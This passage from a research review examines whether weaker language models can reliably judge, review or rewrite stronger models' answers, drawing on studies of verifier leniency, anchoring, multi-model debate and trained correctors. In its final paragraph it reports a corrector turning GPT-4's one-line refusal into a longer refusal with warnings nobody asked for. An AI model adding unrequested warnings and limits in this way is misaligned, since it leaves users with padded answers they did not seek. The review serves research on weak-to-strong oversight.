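Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, address the question more directly. They had six models from earlier or smaller tiers accept or reject patches by GPT-5.4, with the option to report uncertainty. "Weaker" here refers to the tier, because the study did not measure how well the reviewers could solve the tasks themselves.

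When Llama-3.1-8B received an organised summary of the changes but no independently checked results, it caught 70% of the defective patches and rejected 75% of the good ones. When it also received the results of the project's official tests, it caught 98% and rejected none of the good ones. The official tests also decided which patches counted as good, so the reviewer only had to read their results correctly to score this well. Even so, Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times as large, rejected 47% of the good patches when it had the official results.

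A new change to a working product has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues built a version that ran automatic checks, generated its own tests and passed unresolved cases to Llama-3.1-8B. On 121 patches, it caught 76% of the defects but rejected 21 of the 32 good patches. Llama made 19 of those 21 errors, on patches that the automatic checks had left undecided. Weak reviewers can do well when they have decisive evidence, but in this system Llama had to judge most patches without it.

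The source of the diagnosis matters for rewriting too. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of repairing formal descriptions of logic and planning problems. When a language model diagnosed the faults, repair broke 11.8% of the descriptions that had been correct and did more harm than good. When fixed rules diagnosed the faults, repair broke 1.3%. The comparison shows how often repair can break correct descriptions when it relies on a model's diagnosis, though it doesn't involve a weaker reviewer.

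### Finding errors and explaining work

A second model may notice mistakes that the generator misses, even if letting it rewrite the answer would be unwise. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The benefit depended on a capable partner, as the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing itself. Song counted the errors found but didn't measure the quality of any corrected version, so the results don't show whether accuracy would have risen. The comparison is also less certain because all the records of Claude's own reviews are transcriptions that lack the model's original output.

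*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewer could only criticise, and the generator decided how to revise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems alone. With criticism from gpt-oss-20b, it solved 64 and lost none of its right answers. Whether this shows that a weaker reviewer can help depends on how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b could solve alone. Llama-3.1-8B was certainly weaker than the generator, since it could solve almost none of the problems. It objected to two solutions, both wrong, and the final answers stayed the same.

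A rewriter can also help explain work that another model has already done. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, rewrote reports that eight models had written to users after finishing a job. The rewrites reduced the share of unusable replies from 52% to 36%. For Claude Opus 5, probably a more capable model than the rewriter, the share fell from 72% to 47%. Human judges who compared a smaller set of originals and rewrites failed 52% of the originals and 32% of the rewrites. DeepSeek had the full record of the work, so it could explain an unfamiliar name or fill in a missing detail without solving the original problem again.

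## Why does a weaker reviewer overturn right answers and miss wrong ones?

The weaker reviewers in Zhang and Shrestha's experiments failed to correct most errors and overturned enough right answers to lower accuracy. This is partly because a strong model's mistakes are hard to spot and its reasoning is persuasive. Reviewers also tend to follow whatever answer they read, which limits both how many errors they fix and how many right answers they overturn.

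### Stronger models make less visible errors

Much of the evidence comes from a simpler task than review, in which a second model, called a judge or verifier, reads an answer and only accepts or rejects it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models as both generators and judges. Every model attempted 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Every judge then read a sample of each model's right and wrong attempts and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

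Judges usually accepted right answers, whichever model had written them. They accepted more than 70% in most pairings and nearly 100% from the strongest generators. But they rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers as the generators improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. This comparison covered only problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so the drop doesn't simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems.

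If a generator answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a judge that rejects 17% of wrong answers catches fewer than two of the ten errors. Wrongly rejecting just 2% of the right answers would cancel that benefit.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of errors the models make. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other surface-level errors. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from the incomplete list. When a separate model searched the solutions for surface-level errors, it found them less often in those from more capable generators.

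The same experiments help explain why judges reject right answers. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, and their own solutions were wrong more often on harder problems. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections, so most of them had some other cause.

Judges' accuracy rose almost linearly with their own problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the generators got stronger, because both judges missed more of the errors. Weak judges therefore miss a strong model's mistakes partly because those mistakes are also harder for better judges to spot.

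*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 58% of the steps correct. When 29 models judged the same steps, the weaker ones labelled nearly every step as correct.

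Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of incorrect ones. These are the only two rates that fit both its average accuracy across the two kinds of step, 54.3%, and the harmonic mean, 18.4%, which is low when either rate is low. GPT-5 judged at least 79% of each kind correctly. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20B averaged 75.2% with fewer than a third of Llama's parameters.

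The marking rules may exaggerate this leniency. The mathematicians counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself was sound. A judge that misses one early error can therefore mislabel every step that depends on it.

### Fluent reasoning persuades weak judges

A reviewer usually sees the generator's reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning could expose a faulty step, or it could make a wrong answer sound plausible. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, separated these effects by showing ten judges the same answers with and without the reasoning.

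The table covers 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, but the table shows them converted to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
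| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Seeing the answering model's reasoning made the two weaker judges more likely to accept its answers. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to name the woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, reasoned coherently from that mistake and gave the wrong name. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading the reasoning.

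Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead became stricter. It caught most of the wrong answers it had accepted before, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones. Tu and colleagues point out that a right answer can rest on faulty reasoning, so a judge that finds a real flaw in the reasoning may still be wrong to reject the answer.

Qwen3-8B answered 94% of 500 school mathematics problems correctly. When Claude judged those answers, reading the reasoning led it to switch to a wrong rejection on 14% of all answers. It also dropped a larger number of wrong rejections, so the total share of answers it wrongly rejected fell from 32.2% to 27.8%. Both rates are high for such easy problems. One possible reason is that Tu and colleagues asked every judge for an immediate verdict, with no chance to work through the problem first.

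The school problems also show that a judge can score well while catching few wrong answers. When Qwen3-8B could see the reasoning, its verdicts went from 75.2% correct to 94.6%. It reached that score by accepting 99% of the answers, including 87% of the wrong ones, and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 94%.

Most of these judges were larger than the generator. The case of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers is closer to weaker judges reviewing a stronger model, and there the reasoning made every judge more likely to accept them.

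Tu and colleagues also tested whether judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. They added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%, although the answers and the original reasoning were unchanged. Adding irrelevant sentences at the end had a smaller effect. The judges were partly reacting to features unrelated to whether the answer was right.

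A persuasive argument can make a model choose a wrong answer even on questions it almost never misses. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions of this kind, along with a note naming a wrong option. When the note included a false argument for that option written by Claude Opus 5.5, the error rate rose from 1% to 67% if the note came before the question and to 40% if it came after the options. The 40% figure is more relevant here because a reviewer normally reads the answer after the question. It is probably still too high for ordinary review, because Claude was told to be as persuasive as possible, and a generator that makes an honest mistake is not.

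### Reviewers follow the answer they read

Zhang and Shrestha use the term "anchoring" for a reviewer's tendency to keep the generator's answer. They measured it on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly when working alone. After a weaker model's review, the final answer was right 85% of the time when the generator had been the correct one, but only 17% of the time when the reviewer had been. In most of the cases where the reviewer's correct answer was lost, the final answer was the generator's wrong one.

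The self-review tests suggest that this loss comes mostly from reading the other model's answer, and little from making a second attempt. Working alone, Ministral-8B solved 22 of 1,000 mathematics problems that the stronger Qwen3-8B got wrong. It kept all 22 right answers when it reviewed its own solutions, but gave none of them when it reviewed Qwen3-8B's solutions, and 20 of those 22 final answers were the same as Qwen3-8B's.

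The reviewer stays close to the generator's answer but can't reliably tell whether it is right, so this anchoring protects right answers and also leaves wrong ones uncorrected. On average, the stronger model alone was right on about 18.2% of questions and the weaker model alone on 7.5%.

| What the weaker reviewer does | Gained where only it was right | Lost where only the generator was right | Net, in points |
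|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the generator's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always returns its own answer | 7.5 | 18.2 | −10.7 |
| Reviews, as measured | 1.4 | 2.5 | −1.1 |

Another half point of the loss came from questions where both models had been right or both wrong, which brings the total to the 1.6 points that Zhang and Shrestha report. Anchoring prevented about six points of possible corrections, but it also prevented almost 16 points of loss. A weaker reviewer that followed the generator less often, without getting better at telling when to follow it, would do more harm.

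Zhang and Shrestha's attempts to reduce the reviewer's anchoring on the generator's solution are consistent with this explanation. Weaker reviewers kept 19 of the right answers that only they had when the prompt made them commit to an answer first, compared with 20 under the ordinary prompt. The generator's solution was already in the reviewer's input, so the reviewer's supposedly independent answer was often a copy.

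In another test, the reviewer solved the question in a separate call and later saw both solutions without labels. Across stronger and weaker reviewers, when only the reviewer had been right, this raised the share of right answers kept from 42% to nearly 80%. When only the generator had been right, it fell from 86% to between 53% and 60%, depending on the order of the solutions. Weaker reviewers were less accurate than under ordinary review because they often returned to their own wrong answers.

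Persuasive writing may not be the main cause of anchoring. Reviewers were no more likely to abandon a right answer when the generator's solution was longer or when the generator had assigned its words higher probability. They abandoned right answers more often when their own solution was long and uncertain, and weaker reviewers did so more often the further behind the generator they were. These are correlations, and length and probability are only rough measures of how convincing a text is.

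Ni found the same trade-off in a different setting, using questions that Qwen3.5-27B got right only some of the time. The model answered once and then read a short note in which another participant named an option. The experiment varied whether the model's first solution stayed in view.

| First solution | Right answers lost after a wrong note | Wrong answers fixed after a correct note |
|---|---|---|
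| Not shown | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Shown | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The protection was almost as strong when Ni presented the same right solution as another participant's work. This suggests that a worked solution can act as an anchor no matter who wrote it, as the generator's solution does in review. When the correct note came with a sound explanation, the model fixed 71.4% of its errors even with its first solution in view, so an explanation can overcome an anchor that a bare claim can't. The experiment covers only one model and one set of questions, and results may differ for other models.

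### Weak models can also mislead strong ones

The generator usually doesn't receive the reviewer's comments. But some systems send those comments back to it, or have several models discuss a question, and a weaker model can then lead a stronger one to change its answer.

When Zhang and Shrestha had the stronger model review the weaker one's answers, it kept only 40% of the right answers that it alone had found. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Qwen3-8B got this right on its own. After reading a solution by Llama-3.1-8B whose list of primes stopped at 29, it worked out the correct limit but copied the incomplete list and answered 10.

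*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied discussion among three models. Each model first answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasoning and revised its own answer over two rounds. The group's answer was the majority vote. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model and Mistral-7B the weakest. On common-sense questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.0% and Mistral-7B scored 41.6%.

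The table compares a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after the debate.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
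| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |

Two Llama models and one Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points when they debated, even though the stronger Llama models were in the majority. Three copies of Llama debating among themselves lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points, so replacing one Llama with Mistral roughly doubled the loss.

GPT-4o-mini was much more stable. With two copies in the group, the largest drop was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance in samples of 100 questions repeated five times. Debate also helped some mixed groups. A group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on mathematics but lost 1.2 on common sense.

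Across the debates, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other models agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports large gains from debate on logic puzzles in which some characters lie and others tell the truth. Groups solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before the debate and 69% after it. GPT-5 broke any ties in the final vote, which may have inflated the 69%, but the individual models' average accuracy also rose, from 35% to 77%.

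The difference may come from the task. A model can check a proposed solution to such a puzzle against each character's statement, whereas a common-sense question offers little to check an answer against. The models also debated the puzzle one character at a time, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

Even in these puzzles, weaker models were poor at correcting a mistake they shared with the majority. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started in a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer only 3.6% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

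### Lenient judges and damaging reviewers

Judges tend to be too lenient with strong models' wrong answers. Weaker reviewers are lenient too, since they leave most wrong answers uncorrected, but they also change right answers to wrong ones. Leniency toward wrong answers is compatible with this second error but doesn't explain it.

A simple model of the reviewer's task helps. Suppose that the reviewer first accepts or rejects the answer and then writes a full solution. The fix rate f and the break rate b are then

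f = r_w × q

b = r_r × (1 − q′) + (1 − r_r) × s.

Here r_w and r_r are the shares of wrong and right answers that the reviewer rejects, and q and q′ are the shares of its replacements for those wrong and right answers, respectively, that are right. The last term covers copying errors, where s is the share of accepted right answers that the reviewer makes wrong while writing them out again. The equation omits the rare case in which a copying error makes a wrong answer right.

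To fix a wrong answer, a reviewer must reject it and replace it with a right one. If a reviewer rejects 17% of the wrong answers and 40% of its replacements are right, it fixes only about 7% of the wrong answers. A reviewer can break a right answer by rejecting it and substituting a wrong one, or by accepting it but spoiling it. If it rejects 5% of the right answers and replaces four fifths of those with wrong ones, it breaks 4% of the right answers. If it also spoils 3% of the right answers it accepts, the break rate is almost 7%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that a lenient reviewer can have the fix and break rates of about 7% that Zhang and Shrestha measured.

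For a judge that only gives a verdict, s is zero, so some of the breaks could have occurred because Zhang and Shrestha prompted the reviewer for a complete solution. The results in programming, where the break rate was highest, fit this explanation best. The final program was identical to the generator's on only 21% of the tasks, so reviewers usually changed something. A small change can make a program fail its tests, while even heavy rewording does no harm to a mathematical solution as long as the final result stays the same.

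Other results suggest that the request for a full solution isn't the whole explanation. When models reviewed their own answers under the same prompt, they kept 467 of 468 right answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 on knowledge questions, counting only questions that the other model in the pair had got wrong. So rewriting alone is not very error-prone, at least when a model is copying its own work in these two domains.

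The reviewer's ability seems to matter more. Weaker reviewers overturned about 15% of the generator's right answers on questions they couldn't solve alone, but only about 4 or 5% on questions they could. Models also reject right answers without rewriting them, as Shen and colleagues' code reviewers did.

We can only infer how much of the damage comes from copying and how much from wrong rejections, because Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers always wrote a full solution and Zhou and colleagues' judges never did. Giving the same reviewers the same answers, with and without the option to reply "no change", would separate the two causes. If copying is the main cause, the option would prevent most reversals of right answers. If the main cause is reviewers wrongly rejecting answers to problems they can't solve themselves, it would make little difference.

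## Do small models trained as correctors keep a stronger model's accuracy and detail?

In published tests, trained correctors raised weak generators' scores considerably and left the strongest generators' scores roughly unchanged, with small drops in a few cases. These results look better than those of untrained weaker reviewers, although the tests used different models and questions. There is much less evidence about detail, because most tests score only the final answer or an overall preference. The results are also dated, since the newest generator in the four papers discussed here is Llama3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024.

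### How Aligner learns to correct

Each training example for Aligner consists of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions and had open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answer them. GPT-4, human annotators and Llama2-70B-Chat then rewrote the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, but left unchanged any that already met the rules. This produced 50,000 examples.

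GPT-4 and Llama were told to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and to add no outside information. They were not told to check facts or arithmetic. The corrector's training data therefore included many examples of cautious editing, but probably few of corrected arithmetic errors.

Ji and colleagues then trained models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to produce c from x and o. Training minimises

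loss = −average of log μ(c | o, x),

where μ(c | o, x) is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. The average runs over all the examples. The loss falls when the corrector gives a higher probability to each successive token of c.

This loss also has a connection to the output of the whole system. Let π(o | x) be the probability that the generator writes o, and P(c | x) the probability that generator and corrector together end up with c. They can reach c from many different originals, so the chance of reaching it from one particular original can't exceed the total:

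P(c | x) ≥ μ(c | o, x) × π(o | x).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−log P(c | x) ≤ −log μ(c | o, x) − log π(o | x).

The last term depends only on the generator, which doesn't change, so reducing the corrector's loss lowers an upper bound on −log P(c | x). The inequality concerns only how probable the annotators' corrections are, and doesn't guarantee that a rewritten answer to a new question will be as accurate as the original.

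Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to return the original answer unchanged, then trained it on corrections. They compare this warm-up to residual learning, a way of building deep networks in which each block only has to learn what to add to its input.

This should protect good answers in two ways. Practice at copying should reduce the slips a model makes when writing out an answer it has accepted, and the examples that annotators left unchanged should make it less likely to reject answers needlessly. But such training can't give a 7-billion-parameter model the knowledge to recognise a right answer to a problem far beyond its ability, so at best the model learns to copy when it isn't sure.

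The warm-up improved the results, and Ji and colleagues report that 10,000 to 50,000 copying examples worked best. However, they tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the comparison doesn't show whether the warm-up preserves correct answers.

They also recorded a 7-billion-parameter corrector's activations on copied and on corrected answers, and calculated the direction that best separates the two. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations changed how much the corrector rewrote, from copying almost word for word to editing more heavily than usual. The amount of editing, measured as insertions, deletions and substitutions relative to the original's length, rose almost linearly with the multiple (R² ≈ 0.93).

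Ji and colleagues then compared an answer that the corrector rewrote with one that it mostly copied. They found that the activations differed mainly in the early layers, and concluded that these layers determine how much to change and later layers make the change. This comparison uses only two examples, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with the added direction. Both experiments concern how much the corrector edits, and the early layers could just as well lead it to rewrite a correct answer. The direction could in principle be used to make a corrector edit less when the generator is strong, but Ji and colleagues don't report accuracy at different settings.

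### Accuracy gains that shrink toward zero

Ji and colleagues applied the same correctors, without retraining them, to the outputs of 11 generators. The table gives the change for eight of the generators on MATH, a collection of over 12,000 mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Generator | MATH, 2B corrector | MATH, 7B corrector | TruthfulQA, 2B corrector | TruthfulQA, 7B corrector | TruthfulQA, 13B corrector |
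|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +5.65% | +9.44% | +10.0% | +11.8% | +16.9% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +9.62% | +12.83% | +3.9% | +1.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +9.41% | +11.47% | +1.2% | +1.7% | +1.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | +5.41% | +4.35% | +5.1% | +3.2% | +6.1% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.47% | +2.36% | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.33% | +0.37% | +0.7% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Claude 2 | +0.24% | +0.28% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +0.5% |
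| GPT-4 | +0.12% | +0.11% | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |

The gains on MATH shrink toward zero as the generators improve, but none of the 11 generators lost accuracy on MATH, the general-knowledge test MMLU or the programming test HumanEval. The 7B corrector raised GPT-4's results by 0.72% on MMLU and 1.89% on HumanEval. Ji and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the starting score. If they are points, the HumanEval gain is about three of 164 problems.

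The large gains for small generators aren't evidence about weaker correctors. Ji and colleagues built the 7B corrector on Llama2-7B, so it is not obviously weaker than Llama2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 also wrote 43% of the corrections in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what the corrector learned from GPT-4, which would not help when GPT-4 was itself the generator.

The figures also seem fairly noisy. The 2B corrector raised Llama2-70B-Chat's MATH score by more than twice as much as the 7B corrector did, although the 7B corrector did better with the smaller Llama models. Ji and colleagues report no error bars, so it's unclear which of these differences would recur if the experiment were repeated.

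GPT-4's TruthfulQA score fell with all three correctors, by about four, ten and two questions if the percentages refer to all 817 questions. But in a separate check of the 2B corrector, GPT-4's honesty rose by 0.9% with GPT-4 as judge and by 1.1% with human judges. That check may have used other questions, but it is a reason not to read much into the declines.

Counts of fixes and breaks would help to settle whether the 7B corrector does harm. Suppose it turned ten right answers wrong and fixed none. Ten changes would all go the same way by chance about once in 500 times, so this would be good evidence of harm. Now suppose it fixed 20 answers and broke 30. The net loss is again ten, but a difference at least that large would come up by chance about one time in five.

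The counts would also help explain GPT-4's near-zero change on MATH. The corrector may have copied almost everything, or it may have fixed about as many answers as it broke.

### Correctors that rarely see a right answer

The self-corrector of Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, provides the missing rates, although its generators are older. Their training procedure doesn't need anyone to write corrections. It samples many outputs for each problem and scores them with a value function v, which for mathematics is 1 if a program produces the right result and 0 if it doesn't. It then pairs worse outputs with better ones and picks a pair (y, y′) for training with a probability proportional to

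exp(α(v(y′) − v(y)) + β s(y, y′)),

where s measures how similar the two outputs are, and α and β are weights. The procedure thus favours corrections that improve the score and stay close to the original. Outputs of the corrector itself join the pool as training goes on.

The preference for similar pairs serves a purpose like that of Aligner's warm-up, but here the correction in every training pair must score higher than the original. In mathematics, the original is therefore always a wrong program, and the training data contains no examples that the corrector should leave unchanged.

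Welleck and colleagues ran the corrector once on all the generator's programs and once on only the wrong ones, which had to be identified with an answer key. The second score minus the first is the share of problems on which the corrector broke a right program. Dividing that share by the generator's accuracy gives the break rate. The fix rate is the second score's gain over the generator's accuracy, divided by the share of programs that were originally wrong. In this experiment, the generator and corrector both started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, GPT-Neo.

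| Problems | Generator alone | All programs corrected | Only wrong programs corrected | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98% | 1.4% |
| Four arithmetic sets combined | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 57% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 17% | 35% |

On GSM8K, the corrector broke about a third of the generator's correct programs. Accuracy still more than doubled, because so few of the generator's programs were correct to begin with.

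The same small corrector also improved programs written by GPT-3 Instruct, a far larger model. After training on that model's outputs, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 45.9% on GSM8K and from 84.9% to 92.8% on the four arithmetic sets. These gains are notable because GPT-Neo alone scored 28 and 36 points below GPT-3 Instruct. But Welleck and colleagues corrected only the wrong programs in this test, so the corrector could not break a right one.

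A product would have to send every program through the corrector. The accuracy gain would then disappear if the corrector broke more than 25% of GPT-3's correct programs on GSM8K, or more than 9% on the arithmetic sets. If it broke them at the same rates as GPT-Neo's correct programs, accuracy would fall by 3.6 points on GSM8K and stay about the same on the arithmetic sets. The true rates for GPT-3's programs could be higher or lower.

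In another of their experiments, the corrector received a comment on each program, which was simply "Correct" if the program worked. Without comments, correcting everything scored 5.5 points below correcting only the wrong programs. With comments, the difference was 0.6 points. A real system couldn't do this, because the model that wrote the comments had access to the reference solution, but apparently the corrector can leave working programs alone when it is reliably told which ones work.

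### Several drafts and a familiar generator

Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, trained a corrector called LMCor with 250 million parameters. The generator, usually Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, writes five drafts. LMCor reads the input and all five drafts, then writes a final version that can combine parts of several drafts or depart from them. It learns from ordinary task datasets, which pair each input with a reference output, and from the generator's drafts.

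The small model usually wasn't the weaker one on these tasks, although the paper's title suggests it was. Vernikos and colleagues also trained the same small model to do each task directly, without drafts. It scored 59.4 in correcting grammar, against PaLM's 59.9. It scored 45.3 against 35.1 in turning restaurant data into descriptions, and 17.0 against 10.5 in summarising news. PaLM had seen only a handful of examples in its prompt, while the small model had trained on tens or hundreds of thousands.

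One experiment includes a clearly stronger generator. Vernikos and colleagues replaced the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with a smaller and a larger version without retraining the corrector. The scores measure grammar correction by combining the share of edits that were correct with the share of errors found, weighting the first more heavily.

| Generator | Generator alone | Small model alone | Corrected from one draft | Corrected from several drafts |
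|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

Correction gains 13 points with the weakest generator but loses points with the strongest, which was six points ahead of the small model. The loss is 1.8 points when the corrector sees one draft and 0.2 when it sees several. Vernikos and colleagues call the result with several drafts comparable to PaLM's own, which is reasonable for a difference that small. They think diverse drafts keep the corrector from relying too much on the patterns of one generator.

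The loss could come from unfamiliar drafts as well as a capability gap, because the corrector had trained on drafts from the 62B model and not the 540B one. An experiment with Pegasus, a specialised summarising model, suggests that familiarity with the generator matters a good deal. Pegasus scored 23.9 on a measure of two-word overlap with reference summaries, almost seven points more than the small model alone. This time the corrector trained on Pegasus's drafts, and the corrected summaries scored 23.8. Two other overlap measures rose slightly. The corrector brought almost no gain, but it also did almost no damage to the score, even though it was much worse than Pegasus at summarising.

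A corrector with too little training can make a stronger model's output worse even when the capability gap between them is small. When LMCor was trained on only 1,000 grammar examples, its output was worse than PaLM 62B's alone. It matched PaLM 62B at about 10,000 examples and outperformed it with more.

Poor drafts can also make the corrector perform worse. When given PaLM's summaries of news articles, the small model scored 16.5, half a point less than when it wrote summaries without seeing any drafts. Vernikos and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from the low-quality drafts. The effect resembles the anchoring that Zhang and Shrestha found in reviewers, although here the drafts came from the weaker model.

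### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner rewrites a finished answer, so a small model has to reproduce all of a long argument correctly. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects one sentence at a time. The generator writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected sentence until the answer is complete. The loss has the same form as Aligner's, except that the corrector predicts a corrected sentence from the question, the answer so far and the original sentence.

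In one of their training examples, the problem is to find the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The generator correctly wrote the number as 12³ + 5 × 12² + 3 × 12 + 1 but gave the sum as 2,989. The corrected sentence shows the working and gives the sum as 2,485. During use, the generator would continue from that sentence and do the division itself.

The corrector's job is easier in this arrangement because the stronger model still plans the solution and drafts every step. But there is a risk that whole-answer correction doesn't have, because the stronger model builds on any mistake the corrector introduces in an early sentence.

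The test that best fits this question paired an 8-billion-parameter corrector with Llama3-70B-Instruct on 700 problems from the three easiest levels of MATH. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points, or about 25 problems, a larger gain than Aligner produced with any of the three commercial models. The pair became more accurate than Llama3-70B-Instruct alone only after several rounds of correction, possibly because answers that stop after a few sentences are unfinished.

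A corrector as large as the generator, with 70 billion parameters, did hardly better. It added 3.6 points after 15 rounds and at most 4.1 after 20, so the capability gap between corrector and generator seems to have mattered little here. Corrector size mattered more when the generator was the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct. An 8-billion-parameter corrector added 11.3 points, and a 2-billion-parameter one added 6.1.

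These results are encouraging, but the correctors were specialists in this kind of problem, having trained on 3,504 problems from the same collection, with corrections partly by GPT-4. Lou and colleagues expect small correctors to struggle with very difficult questions unlike those in training. GPT-4 graded the answers against the reference solutions. As with Aligner, we don't know how many wrong answers the correctors fixed or how many right answers they made wrong.

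Lou and colleagues repeated the internal analysis on this corrector and found that, on mathematics, more layers seemed to set the amount of correction than in Aligner. They take this to mean that correcting mathematics consists mostly of finding the error.

### Reasoning and detail

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is correct, as the base-12 example shows. Both 2,989 and 2,485 leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so a grader that checks only the final answer would have marked both versions right, even though the correction repaired a real error. The grader would also miss an error of this kind if a corrector introduced it.

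Ji and colleagues report the average length of answers before and after correction, in a unit they don't name.

| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26 | 90 |
| Alpaca-7B | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 128 |
| Vicuna-13B | 148 | 152 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 269 | 202 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 286 | 210 |

After correction, Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were about a quarter shorter, while GPT-4's were 61% longer. Across the generators, the ratio of the longest average length to the shortest fell from almost 11 to about three. The corrector seems to pull answers toward a typical length, perhaps that of its training examples. This would make answers more uniform in length without necessarily removing substance.

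Length is a poor measure of detail because a corrector can shorten an answer by removing only repetition, or lengthen it without adding anything useful. When a user asked for brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 refused in one short sentence. The 13B corrector expanded the refusal into a paragraph, adding a warning about sex with minors, whom the user hadn't mentioned, and a recommendation to try local events. According to Ji and colleagues, GPT-4 often declined such requests outright and the corrector added information about the risks, so at least part of the extra length in GPT-4's corrected answers came from longer refusals.

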